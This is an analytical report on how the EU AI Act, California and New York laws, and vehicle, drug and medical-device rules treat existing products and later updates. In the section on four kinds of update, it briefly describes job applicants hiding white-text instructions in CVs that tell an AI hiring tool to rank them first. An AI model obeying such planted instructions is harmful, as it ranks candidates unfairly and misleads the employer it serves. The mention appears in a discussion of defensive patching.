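Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties begin in December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor can therefore avoid the duties by releasing a system before that date and not significantly changing its design. The exemption has no end date for private customers. The same article sets a fixed deadline for other kinds of existing AI. California and New York have no comparable exemption because their duties apply to the developer or to the release of a model.

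### Who is exempt, and until when

The table is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which shows the old and new wording side by side. The table also fills in the two dates when the high-risk duties begin.

| Group | On the market before | Event that ends the exemption | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 | Significant change in design | None |
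| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Significant change in design | None |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Same two dates | Significant change in design | 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems | 2 August 2027 | None | 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | None | 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of synthetic content (marking duty only) | 2 August 2026 | None | 2 December 2026 |

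Before the 2026 amendment, the cut-off for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The new text ties it to the date the duties begin. When legislators postponed the duties because standards and authorities were late, they therefore also gave vendors longer to qualify for the exemption. They could have postponed the duties and kept the old cut-off, in which case a tool first sold in January 2027 would have had to comply in December of that year.

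In June 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May told clients in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* that the cut-off would stay at August 2026, which would make the delay less useful to companies planning a launch. Even after the amendment, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the new start dates but kept the old cut-off in its answer about existing systems. The same answer gives public authorities until 31 December 2030, five months longer than the law does. Vendors are therefore safer relying on the regulation than on the Commission's answer.

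Only changes made from the start date onwards count, so the vendor can rebuild its tool as often as it likes until 1 December 2027 and still qualify. The exemption covers "operators", which includes employers who use a system as well as the company that sells it. An employer with an exempt tool is therefore also exempt from the Act's duties for users, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the system.

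Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 even if their systems have not changed. The AI Act's *Recital 177* (European Commission) gives "public accountability" as the reason. Legislators kept the 2030 deadline when they postponed the start of the duties, which cut the time between the two from four years to 32 months for stand-alone systems. The deadline depends on whether a system is intended for public authorities, so a vendor that sells one hiring tool to supermarkets and city councils would seem to need a compliant version for the councils by 2030, but could leave the supermarkets on the old one.

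The large-scale IT systems are EU databases for borders, visas, asylum and police cooperation. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) groups them under the EU's "area of freedom, security and justice". Their AI components have until the end of 2030 to comply with the Act. In the meantime, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account whenever it evaluates one of these databases or amends the law behind it. Even so, asylum seekers and visa applicants may wait longer for the Act's protections than anyone else whose protections have a guaranteed start date.

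General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have a simpler rule. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the duties. This group includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, but not GPT-5, which was released five days after the cut-off and had to comply from the start. Developers of older models may struggle to document training that they finished years ago. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they therefore don't have to retrain a model where that is impossible, or recover information about training data where that would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

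### Four months to mark AI-generated content

The shortest transition period ended on 2 December 2026. A company that launched an image generator in July 2026 had until then to add machine-readable marks to its output, while one that launched on 3 August had to mark images from the first day. Companies that miss the deadline risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

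Several governments had opposed any extra time. In written comments in early 2026 on a revised draft of the European Commission's proposal, Poland called the original date a "key red line". It argued that online platforms, fact-checkers and regulators need the marks to recognise synthetic content, particularly around elections. Austria thought companies had already had enough time. Belgium, Greece and Spain also objected to the six months then proposed. Germany wanted a further year for generators used only in industry, and the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for twelve months for everyone.

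Developers of hosted generators can meet a short deadline, but copies that people have already downloaded will go on producing unmarked images.

### One sale protects later sales

The high-risk exemption differs from ordinary EU product law, which applies unit by unit. According to Recital 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged". Vendors need no further certification for those later units.

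Suppose a vendor sells its hiring tool to a supermarket chain on 15 November 2027, seventeen days before the duties begin. The chain can keep using it afterwards. If a hotel group buys the same version in March 2029, recital 39 exempts that copy too, so neither the vendor nor the hotel group has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for it. This applies even though the hotel group had no tool to protect in 2027 and the vendor has known about the duties since 2024.

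A competitor that makes its first sale on 2 December 2027 gets no exemption, because the first unit must be on the market *before* that date. It needs a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements). Both tools may compete for the hotel group's business in 2029, and the exempt one can be cheaper because its provider doesn't have these costs.

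The emergency-braking rules for cars included a later date that ended sales of existing models without the system. Private users of high-risk AI face no equivalent date. A similar rule for cars would have let a manufacturer keep selling a 2021 hatchback without emergency braking for as long as it left the design unchanged.

Suppose that in 2030 the vendor adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings. If this is a significant change, the new version must comply fully, including a conformity assessment. It is less clear whether the old copies must comply too. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) interprets an earlier draft of the recital as requiring the vendor, after a substantial modification, to make copies already in operation compliant as well as all future ones. The final recital requires the provider to comply after a significant change to "that AI system", but it doesn't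 mention unchanged copies.

The old version's exemption may depend on whether the video version counts as a new system or a change to the existing one. If it is new, the vendor can sell both versions and the old one stays exempt. If it is a change, the supermarket chain's copy might lose its exemption because of a feature the chain never installed. Vendors therefore have a reason to give a redesigned tool a new name and keep the old one on sale. It would make more sense to keep the chain's unchanged copy exempt and stop new sales of the old version once a compliant successor exists, but Article 111 does not provide for this.

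Vendors face a further risk because the rule appears in a recital rather than an article. DIGITALEUROPE asked legislators to write it into Article 111 itself, arguing that a recital did not give companies or authorities enough certainty, but they left it in the recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override the articles, and Article 111 refers only to systems "placed on the market" before the date. A competitor or a rejected applicant could argue that this phrase applies to each unit separately, as it usually does, and that the hotel group's copy must therefore comply. The recital makes that argument hard to win, though a vendor planning to sell an old tool for ten years might still want to prepare for it.

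### What counts as the same product in hosted software

A car is plainly one unit. The vendor of a hosted hiring tool runs one program on its servers, and a "unit" could be the whole service, each customer's contract or each recruiter's account. The tool also has no equivalent of the file an approval authority holds describing a car's type.

Under Recital 39, later customers are exempt on any of these readings if the type and model are the same, so the choice matters less for them. But there must still have been a first unit. Testing and development before release mostly fall outside the Act, as Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. If the vendor gave three employers a free trial version in November 2027, an authority might treat that as a first supply or as a test. A signed contract and a service that recruiters use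 for real vacancies would be better evidence of a first supply.

"Type" and "model" are harder to apply, because the AI Act defines neither for this purpose. "Model" is used here as in "car model" and doesn't refer to the language model inside the tool. If everything sold under one name were the same type, a vendor could replace the whole program and keep the exemption by keeping the name. If every release were a new type, a security patch in January 2028 would end the exemption, which would give vendors a reason to leave known flaws unfixed. The recital seems to set a test between these extremes, based on whether the design has changed significantly. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification" under the Act.

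Schnurr's example of a retailer's hiring tool shows how blurred the boundary can be. In one variant, the retailer's staff use the vendor's own settings to change how the tool weighs applicants' qualities and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code is the same as every other customer's, but the tool now selects different people. It would be odd to call this a separate type, since the vendor designed the tool to be adjusted. In another variant, the vendor keeps the name and screens but replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects how accurate the predictions are.

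With a hosted tool, such a replacement usually reaches every customer at once. If it is significant, the supermarket chain and the hotel group both lose their exemption, whether or not they wanted the new model. The vendor may have had no choice either, because the company that supplies the language model can retire it. Vehicle rules sometimes allow old-standard parts for old vehicles, but Article 111 has no rule for replacement parts. An exemption that looks permanent may therefore last only as long as the supplier keeps the old language model running. A vendor that built its tool on a downloaded open-weight model does not have this problem.

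Authorities will also struggle to establish the original design. Schnurr treats a system's conformity assessment as the reference point for judging later changes, but an exempt tool may not have needed one. An inspector in 2029 would have to work out from the vendor's own records which design was on sale on 1 December 2027. Unlike the American rules for old drugs, Article 111 does not specify who must prove that a product qualifies, so a careful vendor will keep a dated copy of the software and its first contract.

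### The argument over a loophole

While the amendment was under negotiation, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told the news site Tech Policy Press that the exemption was "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in the law (Soares, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2 April 2026). He objected mainly that companies gain by releasing systems before the duties apply, and gain most by releasing the riskiest ones early, since those carry the most duties.

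Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before 2 December 2027, for example, could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that a large part of the high-risk systems sold before the deadline would never have to comply.

In its comments on the draft, Spain's government warned that the exemption left existing systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight" and asked that all of them comply by 2 August 2030, the same deadline as for systems for public authorities. It described this change as highly desirable but not a red line. The final law does not include it.

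In 2024, legislators justified an exemption in recital 177 on the grounds that it provides legal certainty, gives operators time to adapt and avoids disrupting the market, partly by letting people continue to use existing systems. DIGITALEUROPE calls the exemption "a crucial safeguard" and argues that the idea of an individual product unit doesn't suit software that vendors distribute and update through complex supply chains. It adds that, because some products take a long time to develop and certify, the law should be based on when the product model, not each unit, came onto the market.

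These are good reasons to protect the supermarket chain, which bought a lawful tool, trained its recruiters and might have to replace the tool at short notice if the vendor could not adapt it. They are much weaker for the hotel group, which buys in 2029 and can choose a compliant tool. DIGITALEUROPE is right that counting units of hosted software is awkward, but legislators could have counted customers instead and exempted only those with a contract before the cut-off.

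Legal certainty does not require an open-ended exemption either. A deadline of August 2030 would have given companies the same certainty and four years' notice. Legislators evidently thought that date workable for systems used by public authorities, some of which are harder to replace than a supermarket's hiring software. Spain's proposal would have forced some owners to replace tools they could have used for longer, but it would have given them 32 months to do so.

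The critics may overstate how many systems will stay exempt for good. Software vendors compete by improving their products, and a vendor that wants to keep its exemption can't improve the design much. Large employers may also ask for tools that meet the Act, even if the law doesn't require it. The systems most likely to remain exempt are those that nobody is developing further but that still work well enough to sell, and those that customers run on their own machines. It is unknown whether companies are bringing launches forward, but the incentive Lagodinsky described will grow during 2027 as the cut-off approaches. No authority has to keep a list of the systems that qualify.

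### Laws that bind exempt systems

The AI Act's prohibitions apply regardless of when a system was first sold. For example, a company may not use AI to detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If the hiring tool had a module that detected the emotions of staff seeking promotion, the vendor could not defend it on the grounds that the tool was sold in 2027.

The prohibitions also include the new ban on sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council applied the ban both to generators built for the purpose and to systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. The maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, is more than double the one for missing marks.

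Read literally, Article 111 exempts old high-risk systems from everything in the Act except the prohibitions. The vendor of an old chatbot that interviews job applicants would then have no duty to tell them they are dealing with a chatbot, while the vendor of one that answers questions about parcel deliveries would. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and a court might read the exemption as covering only the high-risk duties. A vendor would be unwise to rely on the literal reading, since adding a notice costs almost nothing.

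Other laws still apply alongside the Act. Under EU data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for processing applicants' data, and applicants have rights when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Equality law forbids discrimination in recruitment whether a person or a program ranks the applicants. Medical devices that contain AI must also comply with medical device law.

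These laws reduce the exemption's effect but don't replace the duties it removes. The high-risk rules require the vendor to examine its training data for bias and document its tests before selling the tool. A rejected applicant can sue afterwards under equality law, but has to suspect discrimination and then find evidence of how the tool ranked people. The vendor of an exempt tool may never have produced that evidence.

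### Existing models in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It regulates developers of "frontier" models, meaning models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but not the employers, hospitals or other organisations that use them.

Some of its duties apply when a developer releases a model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A model that the developer released in 2025 and has not substantially modified needs no report.

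Other duties apply to the developer and cover its older models. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models, follow it and review it every year. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within fifteen days, no matter when they released the model involved. For example, if someone steals the parameters of a 2025 model and a person is injured as a result, the developer must report it.

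New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators amended it in early 2026 to bring it close to California's law. Like California's law, it puts its duties on developers and requires reports for new and substantially modified models, but it allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A frontier model released in October 2026 needs a report in California but not in New York until its developer substantially modifies it. This gap matters little, because anyone in New York can read the report published for California.

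Neither state needed an elaborate transitional provision. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident is ongoing work, like Shavell's tank inspections, so there was little reason to exempt old models from it. The release reports don't apply to old models. The states also require much less than the EU does. A developer can meet their disclosure requirements without redesigning anything, whereas a hiring-tool vendor may have to rebuild its product to comply with the AI Act.

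The drawback is that no one has to re-examine an old model just because testing has improved. A new test in 2028 might reveal dangerous abilities that a developer could not have measured in 2025. A large developer must retest older models if its own framework commits it to doing so, but the rules on release reports do not otherwise require it. Developers will eventually retire most hosted models, which limits the problem, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model can remain after the developer has lost interest in them or shut down. The EU's August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models does not cover those copies, because it applies to the company that released the model.

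## When an update brings a product under the new rules

The AI Act's exemption for existing high-risk systems lasts until a system's design changes significantly, so a hiring-tool vendor needs to know which updates count as significant. Vehicle and drug regulators make a similar distinction when a company changes an approved product.

If even minor changes bring a product under the new rules, companies will put off repairs. Suppose a hiring tool misreads foreign diplomas and the vendor could fix this for €20,000. If the fix would end the tool's exemption and full compliance costs €300,000, the vendor may well leave the flaw alone. If only major changes count, a company can rebuild a product piece by piece and go on selling it under an approval meant for a different product.

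It also matters which earlier version inspectors compare an update with. Suppose a rule allows any update that changes less than 5% of the tool's shortlisting decisions. If inspectors compare each update with the version before it, a vendor can release an update every month that changes 4% of decisions, and by December up to 48% may differ from those of the version inspectors first saw. If they compare each update with that first version, the second update may exceed the limit.

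### How a car maker updates approved software

In Regulation No. 156, the UN (2021) sets out what manufacturers must do before they change the software in a vehicle. It covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit updates, and works as follows:

1. The manufacturer sets up a software update management system, meaning its procedures for checking, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate for up to three years.
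2. The manufacturer applies for approval of the update process for a type of vehicle. The authority tests a vehicle to verify that the documented measures are in place.
3. Before each update, the manufacturer identifies the vehicles that should receive it, checks that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software, and assesses whether it affects any approved system, such as the steering.
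4. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records the assessment and releases the update without asking anyone.
5. If it does, the manufacturer goes to the authority that approved the system. The authority can accept that the existing approval still covers the vehicle, ask for more tests, extend the approval or refuse. A large enough change needs a new approval.
6. The manufacturer tells the user what the update will change, then installs it. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

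Most vehicle regulations rely on testing a product, but *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the British approval authority VCA, describes this one as "audit based". VCA's auditors examine the company's management system and interview the people involved. No authority could examine every patch for every car, so it examines the company that will decide which patches matter. If the company's certificate expires, its existing vehicle approvals remain valid, but it needs a current certificate to apply for new ones.

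The assessment in step 3 decides most cases. The manufacturer must consider whether the approval documents will need new entries, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any change to the vehicle's functions affects its approval. It must also check whether the update adds, alters or enables a function that was not present or enabled at approval. A manufacturer therefore can't obtain approval with a feature installed but switched off, then activate it later without an assessment. Because the comparison is with the vehicle as approved, a long series of small updates should not escape assessment either.

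### A software number for each regulation

A car's approval mark cannot show which software the car is running. Regulation No. 156 therefore uses an identifier called the RXSWIN ("Regulation X Software Identification Number"), where X is the number of the relevant regulation. For example, the R79SWIN identifies all the software that matters for approval under Regulation No. 79, on steering.

The number changes only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. A car could receive ten patches to its steering software and keep the same R79SWIN, as long as none of them affected the steering approval. The manufacturer must keep a register of the software versions each number covers, and authorities can audit it.

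Kai Frederik Zastrow, who chaired the technical committee of the car makers' association OICA, gives an example in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System* (2021). A manufacturer develops software that affects compliance with the steering regulation. The authority extends approval 00322 from extension 00 to extension 01, and the software identification number, R79SWIN, changes from 0023 to 0024. The manufacturer tells the authorities that cars already registered may use number 0024, and owners can then install the new software. At a periodic inspection, an inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and check that the software is authorised.

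The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) made the regulation compulsory in stages across the EU. From 6 July 2022, the regulation applied to new types of vehicle only if the manufacturer sent out updates after registration that affected approved characteristics. In July 2024 it began to apply to all new types, and to existing types that received such updates. It has applied to all new complete vehicles since 7 July 2026, and will apply to vehicles built in stages by several companies from July 2029. Manufacturers that did not update approved software after sale therefore had up to four years longer to comply. The EU published the law in November 2022, four months after the first stage began.

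### Cars already on the road

Approval law deals mainly with designs and new vehicles. Once a car is registered, national registration law usually governs it, and these laws were not written for cars whose approved features change with an update. Zastrow listed this as an open point in 2021. In June 2025 experts were still discussing how countries might handle updates in registration documents, according to UNECE's *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation* (2025).

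Suppose a hatchback meets the 02 series of a braking regulation, and four years after production ends the manufacturer wants to improve the car's braking software. The authority may have closed the approval when production ended. The regulation may have been updated to the 03 series, which the car's old sensors cannot meet. Or the manufacturer may have fitted different hardware to later cars, so new and old cars need different software under the same approval.

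UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), which also covers eight other regulations, addresses all three problems. It would let manufacturers apply for new approvals that distinguish software for registered cars from software for new ones when the regulation or the hardware has changed. Authorities would avoid repeating tests where possible. Production would not count as definitively discontinued while a manufacturer was still obtaining extensions for updates to registered cars.

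The proposal would keep old cars repairable, but it would also let manufacturers keep changing them under requirements that no longer apply to new cars. That tradeoff seems reasonable. Without the proposal, a manufacturer might have to leave a known weakness in the hatchback's brakes because no authority could approve the better software.

The forum has not settled the matter. UNECE's *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* would extend the software-number provisions to the earlier series of several regulations, under which older cars hold their approvals. It would also drop a requirement that automated lane keeping and driver assistance meet the latest version of Regulation No. 156. In September 2026 the responsible working party discussed the package and asked for a revised text for its next session.

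Governments and manufacturers also disagree about how widely to use RXSWINs. The original regulation lets manufacturers declare their software versions instead. UNECE's *UN R156* (2024), an April proposal, would have made RXSWINs compulsory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without them by 2028. In November 2025 the forum adopted a new series of amendments on RXSWINs, with 42 of the 43 parties present voting in favour and none against, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Experts then had to interpret the amendments. Under the interpretation in UNECE's *UN R156*, updating a registered car requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system that approval covers.

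In February 2026, OICA doubted that writing the numbers into each regulation would add anything and warned of circular references between those regulations and No. 156. UNECE's *UN R156* (2026) records France's reply that the forum had set no deadline but wanted the work done promptly. OICA has a point about the paperwork, but if the number appears only in No. 156, the authority that extends a steering approval has nowhere in its own forms to record it.

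Another dispute concerns the audits. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the manufacturer's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made both assessment and enforcement harder. It proposed that the same authority do both. British commenters warned that the proposal would have "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities, since one management system covers the whole company. In September 2025, several governments had already opposed automatically recognising one another's certificates, according to UNECE's *UN R156* (2025). By May 2026, Germany and the United Kingdom had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a common proposal.

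Even a complete set of numbers would not show which cars have received an update. Manufacturers must list the vehicles an update is meant for. But according to *Topic Group XXII on Dynamic Vehicle Characteristics*, from EReg, the association of European registration authorities, manufacturers have no clear obligation to register which vehicles received it.

### Classes of change for medicines

Drug regulators sort changes to a medicine into several categories by how much each could affect its quality, safety or effectiveness, and make companies wait longer before making the riskier ones. The EU's rules date from a 2008 regulation on variations, and the American ones are in the FDA's regulations on supplements to approved applications.

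| Risk | EU class and example | US class and example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Type IA: make the change, report it within about a year. Dropping one of several factories | Annual report: make the change, list it in the next report. Removing a colouring |
| Moderate | Type IB: notify the regulator and wait 30 days for objections. Extending the shelf life | Notice: notify FDA and start, either at once or after 30 days. Adding a stronger warning to the label |
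| High | Type II: wait for approval. Treating an additional disease | Prior approval: wait for approval. Changing the inactive ingredients |

The classes partly reflect convention. A longer shelf life usually requires advance notice in the EU, but an American company can include the change in its annual report if the data come from a testing protocol that FDA has already approved. Regulators publish long lists of examples, so companies rarely have to argue from general principles. If a change fits no category, the EU treats it as type IB by default, which gives the regulator a chance to object without holding up every unlisted change for a full assessment. A new active substance or strength falls outside all three classes and needs an assessment like the one for a new medicine.

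The US and the EU both let drug companies make changes that improve safety before regulators check the details. American companies can add a stronger warning straight away because delay could harm patients, even though FDA may later disagree with the wording. Under the EU's emergency procedure, a company that learns of a new risk can restrict a medicine's use on its own initiative, and the restriction stands if the regulator raises no objection within 24 hours. The company then has fifteen days to file the formal application.

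This freedom also affects who is responsible for an unfixed flaw. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient who had lost part of an arm after an injection hold the drug's manufacturer liable for an inadequate warning, because the company could have strengthened the label without waiting for FDA approval. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who could not have changed their labels alone because generic labels must match the original's. An AI vendor that would lose its legal status by fixing a flaw could not use quite the same defence, since it would still be free to make the fix, though it would have a strong commercial reason not to.

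### Approving future changes in advance

A developer of AI for medical devices may want to retrain its model several times a year. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a device that reached the market by comparison with an older one needs a new application if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining often could have that effect, and each application might take longer than the time between versions.

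In December 2022 Congress gave FDA express power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in its original application, and can then make them without a new one. FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for making them, including how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update
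- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in a separate set of test images. The company can release a retrained version that finds 93% and update the instructions, but hospitals keep the old version if the new one finds only 88%.

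The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so the company could not use it to start detecting tumours. FDA also expects the plan to cover a limited number of changes that the company can specify and test, so it can't be a general permission to improve the model. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, and rewriting the plan normally requires a new application. To guard against gradual drift, Congress also allowed only the version that FDA cleared, without the changes later made under its plan, to serve as the comparison for another company's device. A chain of comparisons like the one that led to the metal hips therefore can't include versions that FDA never reviewed.

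FDA had accepted such plans before Congress acted. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for modifying it later.

A weak test can undermine a good plan. Suppose the retrained X-ray model finds only 88% of collapsed lungs, and the test set contains 200 of them. The model will find 180 or more by luck, and pass, in more than one test out of five. If the company retrains five times and produces equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. With 2,000 collapsed lungs in the test set, that chance falls below 2%. A regulator approving a plan therefore has to look at the size of the test and the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

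### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act borrows the idea of planned changes. Under Article 3, a change to a high-risk system after its release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The system then needs a new assessment, even if the provider makes no further sales and only one customer still uses it.

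Article 43 adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a vendor could document that its hiring tool will retrain every quarter on recent applications, and set limits on how much its accuracy and its results for men and women may change.

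These plans only partly resemble FDA's, because FDA reviews a company's plan before the device goes on sale. For hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so it also approves its own plan. A regulator may first see the plan years later, after a complaint. A provider could write the plan so broadly that almost any change would count as foreseen. However, the documentation has to explain how the system will keep complying, and an authority could reject a plan that doesn't explain this.

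The word "affected" is also unclear. If retraining raises a tool's accuracy from 90% to 93%, the tool complies at least as well as before on that point. Requiring a new assessment for every improvement would make little sense, but a higher average can hide a drop in accuracy for one group of applicants. The provider has to test the new version to find out whether compliance has changed, and that testing is much of the work of a new assessment.

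For systems already on the market, Article 111 refers instead to "significant changes" in design. Recital 177 equates this phrase with "substantial modification", but the definition of that term doesn't fit a system that was never assessed. The allowance for changes planned in the initial assessment appears to be of no use to the vendor of an exempt tool, because the tool never had one. And an update can hardly affect the tool's compliance with requirements it never had to meet.

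An authority could ask whether the update would have affected compliance if the tool had been compliant before. It could also disregard compliance and compare the old design with the new one. The second approach is easier to apply and closer to the wording of Article 111, but it gives less weight to whether the change matters for safety. Under either approach, a vendor would be wise to write down its planned updates before December 2027, though the Act does not guarantee that the plan will count.

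EU medical device law offers a precedent, because its extensions for old devices also depend on the devices not changing significantly. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, classifies security updates and corrections of harmless errors as non-significant, and a changed algorithm or a major change of operating system as significant. If authorities read the AI Act the same way, a vendor could patch an exempt hiring tool freely but might lose the exemption by retraining the model.

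### Modifying another company's general-purpose model

Thousands of companies adapt general-purpose models that others have built. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a company takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training computation to adapt the model.

If a developer trained a model with *C* operations and another company modifies it with *M*, the second company becomes a provider when

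*M* > *C* / 3

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 10²⁴. A company that adapts the model to legal documents with 10²¹ operations uses about 0.03% of the original amount, far below the limit. If the company does not know *C* and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace it with 10²⁵ for models in the Act's stricter "systemic risk" class and 10²³ for others. A company that exceeds the limit with a model outside that class has to document only its own modification, including the new training data.

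The test is easy to apply and spares small companies from documenting a model they did not build. But computation is a poor measure of what a modification does. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the original computation, whereas a company could cross the line by training on millions of harmless textbooks. The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the limit at first and said that it might revise the test. (The high-risk rules still apply to anyone who builds a hiring tool on such a model, however little computation they use.)

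The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer. Instead, the guidelines treat everything it later builds on the same large training run as one model. The developer could therefore update a model many times without legally creating a new one, though it must keep its documentation up to date. Once it starts another large training run, it has a new model.

### Four updates under three sets of rules

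A pill has no software to update, so the table uses the FDA's rules for AI-enabled devices. The drug changes closest to a software update are discussed below the table. The AI Act column applies to a high-risk system that has already passed its first assessment.

| Update | Car with automated lane keeping, UN rules | AI-enabled device, FDA rules | High-risk system, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Manufacturer records it and releases it | No new application if it does nothing else | No new assessment |
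| Retrained model | Extension, probably with new tests | No new application if it follows an approved plan; otherwise probably a new one | No new assessment if planned; otherwise depends on compliance |
| New underlying model | Extension with new tests, or new approval | Probably a new application | Probably a new assessment |
| New use | Approval under the regulation that covers the new function | New application | New assessment |

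A patch that only closes a hole in the login page is easy to classify under all three. Other patches are harder. Some applicants hide instructions in white text in their CVs, telling the hiring tool to rank them first. A patch that makes the tool ignore hidden text improves its security but also changes who gets an interview. Car makers have to ask whether the old test results still cover the product, and that question works well here too. If testing shows that the tool still ranks ordinary CVs the same way, the patch has not changed the design in any way that matters, and an exempt vendor should be able to release it and keep its exemption.

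The rules differ most on retraining. FDA and the AI Act both make retraining easier for a developer that has planned for it in advance, while a car maker must return to the authority each time an update affects an approved function. For medicines, the closest equivalent is a new manufacturing process for the same substance, which can fall into any of the three classes depending on the risk. For an exempt hiring tool, retraining is the least predictable case, because the tool was never assessed and the vendor therefore has no assessed plan to rely on.

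Replacing the underlying model is closer to changing a medicine's active substance. A recital to the AI Act gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment. Switching to a different language model can change errors and biases throughout a hiring tool. A vendor that makes this switch in an exempt tool should expect to lose the exemption, even if its supplier forced the change.

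A new use can require a fresh assessment even if nobody changes the code. Suppose an employer has an exempt tool for ranking applicants and starts using it to choose which staff to dismiss. The definition of substantial modification covers a change of purpose, but Article 111 refers to changes in design, and the tool's design has not changed. The employer could therefore argue that the exemption continues. A regulator could answer that the recital makes the two phrases equivalent, and that the employer has taken on the provider's duties by giving the system a new purpose. American drug law separates the user from the maker more clearly. A doctor may prescribe an approved medicine for a use that the FDA has not reviewed, but the company needs the FDA's approval before promoting that use.

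## Applying new requirements to products already in use

If new rules apply to existing products only after a significant change, they may never cover a hiring tool that runs on an employer's server for years without an update or a new use. To change or remove such a tool, a government has to act on a product that its maker has already handed over. Vehicle regulators do this mainly for defects, while drug regulators can act on most new evidence of serious risk because companies need a valid approval for every batch they ship. With AI, a regulator's ability to do this depends largely on whether the developer still controls the system.

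### Vehicle recalls

American manufacturers must recall a vehicle if it has a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk or if it breaches a federal safety standard. Once they conclude that either is true, they have five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and normally another 60 days to write to owners. They must then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price, and they can't charge the owner for this if the first buyer bought it within the past fifteen years. NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation, but manufacturers usually agree to one before it does.

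A vehicle normally has to meet only the standards in force when the manufacturer built it, even if they later become stricter. A car built in August 2029, a month before NHTSA's emergency-braking rule starts to apply, doesn't have to detect pedestrians in the dark, and its owner can't demand an upgrade later. But if the same car brakes hard on an empty motorway, NHTSA can treat that as a defect, even if no standard covered the problem when the car was built. New evidence about a particular model can therefore lead to changes in cars already in use.

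### Reflective tape for old trailers

In 1999, American regulators took the rare step of applying a new-vehicle standard to lorry trailers already in use, which drivers often fail to see at night. NHTSA had required reflective tape or reflectors on large trailers built from December 1993. The Federal Highway Administration's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (1999) extended the requirement to older trailers. The agency had never before made trucking companies refit vehicles to meet a new-vehicle standard, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking (1999). The companies operating the trailers, not the manufacturers, were responsible for complying and had two years to do so.

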